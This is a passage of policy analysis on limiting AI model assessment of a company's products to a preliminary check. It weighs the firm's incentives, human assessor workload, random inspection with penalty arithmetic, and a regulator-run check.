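The main argument for limiting AI assessment to a preliminary check is that a company's incentives change once others rely on a pass. If Veldmark runs a model privately to find faults before a regulator does, it wants an accurate answer, because a false pass would leave faults for the regulator to find. Once a pass can win customers or satisfy a regulator, Veldmark wants one whether or not it is accurate. The same model with the same prompt can therefore be useful for a private check but unreliable when others depend on the result. Under this approach, Veldmark would have reason to investigate a fail, but customers and regulators would not treat a pass as grounds for trusting the product.

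The limit means that people have to do the final assessments. Marino and colleagues quote an upper estimate of two and a half days per assessment. At that rate, 200 products would take one person 500 working days, or more than two years. A shortage of assessors could delay good products along with bad ones, and the delay would be hardest on small companies. Overworked reviewers might also approve whatever the model had passed, so the human check would add work but little protection.

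A regulator could instead inspect a random sample. Checking 40 of the 200 products would take 100 days, and every supplier would face a one-in-five chance of inspection. This deters cheating only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an inspection always finds the fault, and a supplier weighs only the money:

expected gain from a false pass = value of the pass − (chance of inspection × penalty)

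If a product has a one-in-five chance of being inspected, the penalty for cheating has to be more than five times the value of the pass to make cheating unprofitable. If inspectors find only half of the faults, the penalty has to be more than ten times that value. Sampling also doesn't protect borrowers whom a faulty product harms before anyone inspects it, which is a reason to have people check every product that could do serious damage.

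The regulator could also run the preliminary check itself. It would choose the model, keep the prompt confidential and receive every verdict, so Veldmark could not pick a lenient assessor or discard a failing verdict. But Veldmark would still fill in the form, and the inspector would still have to ask a bank to stop the software.
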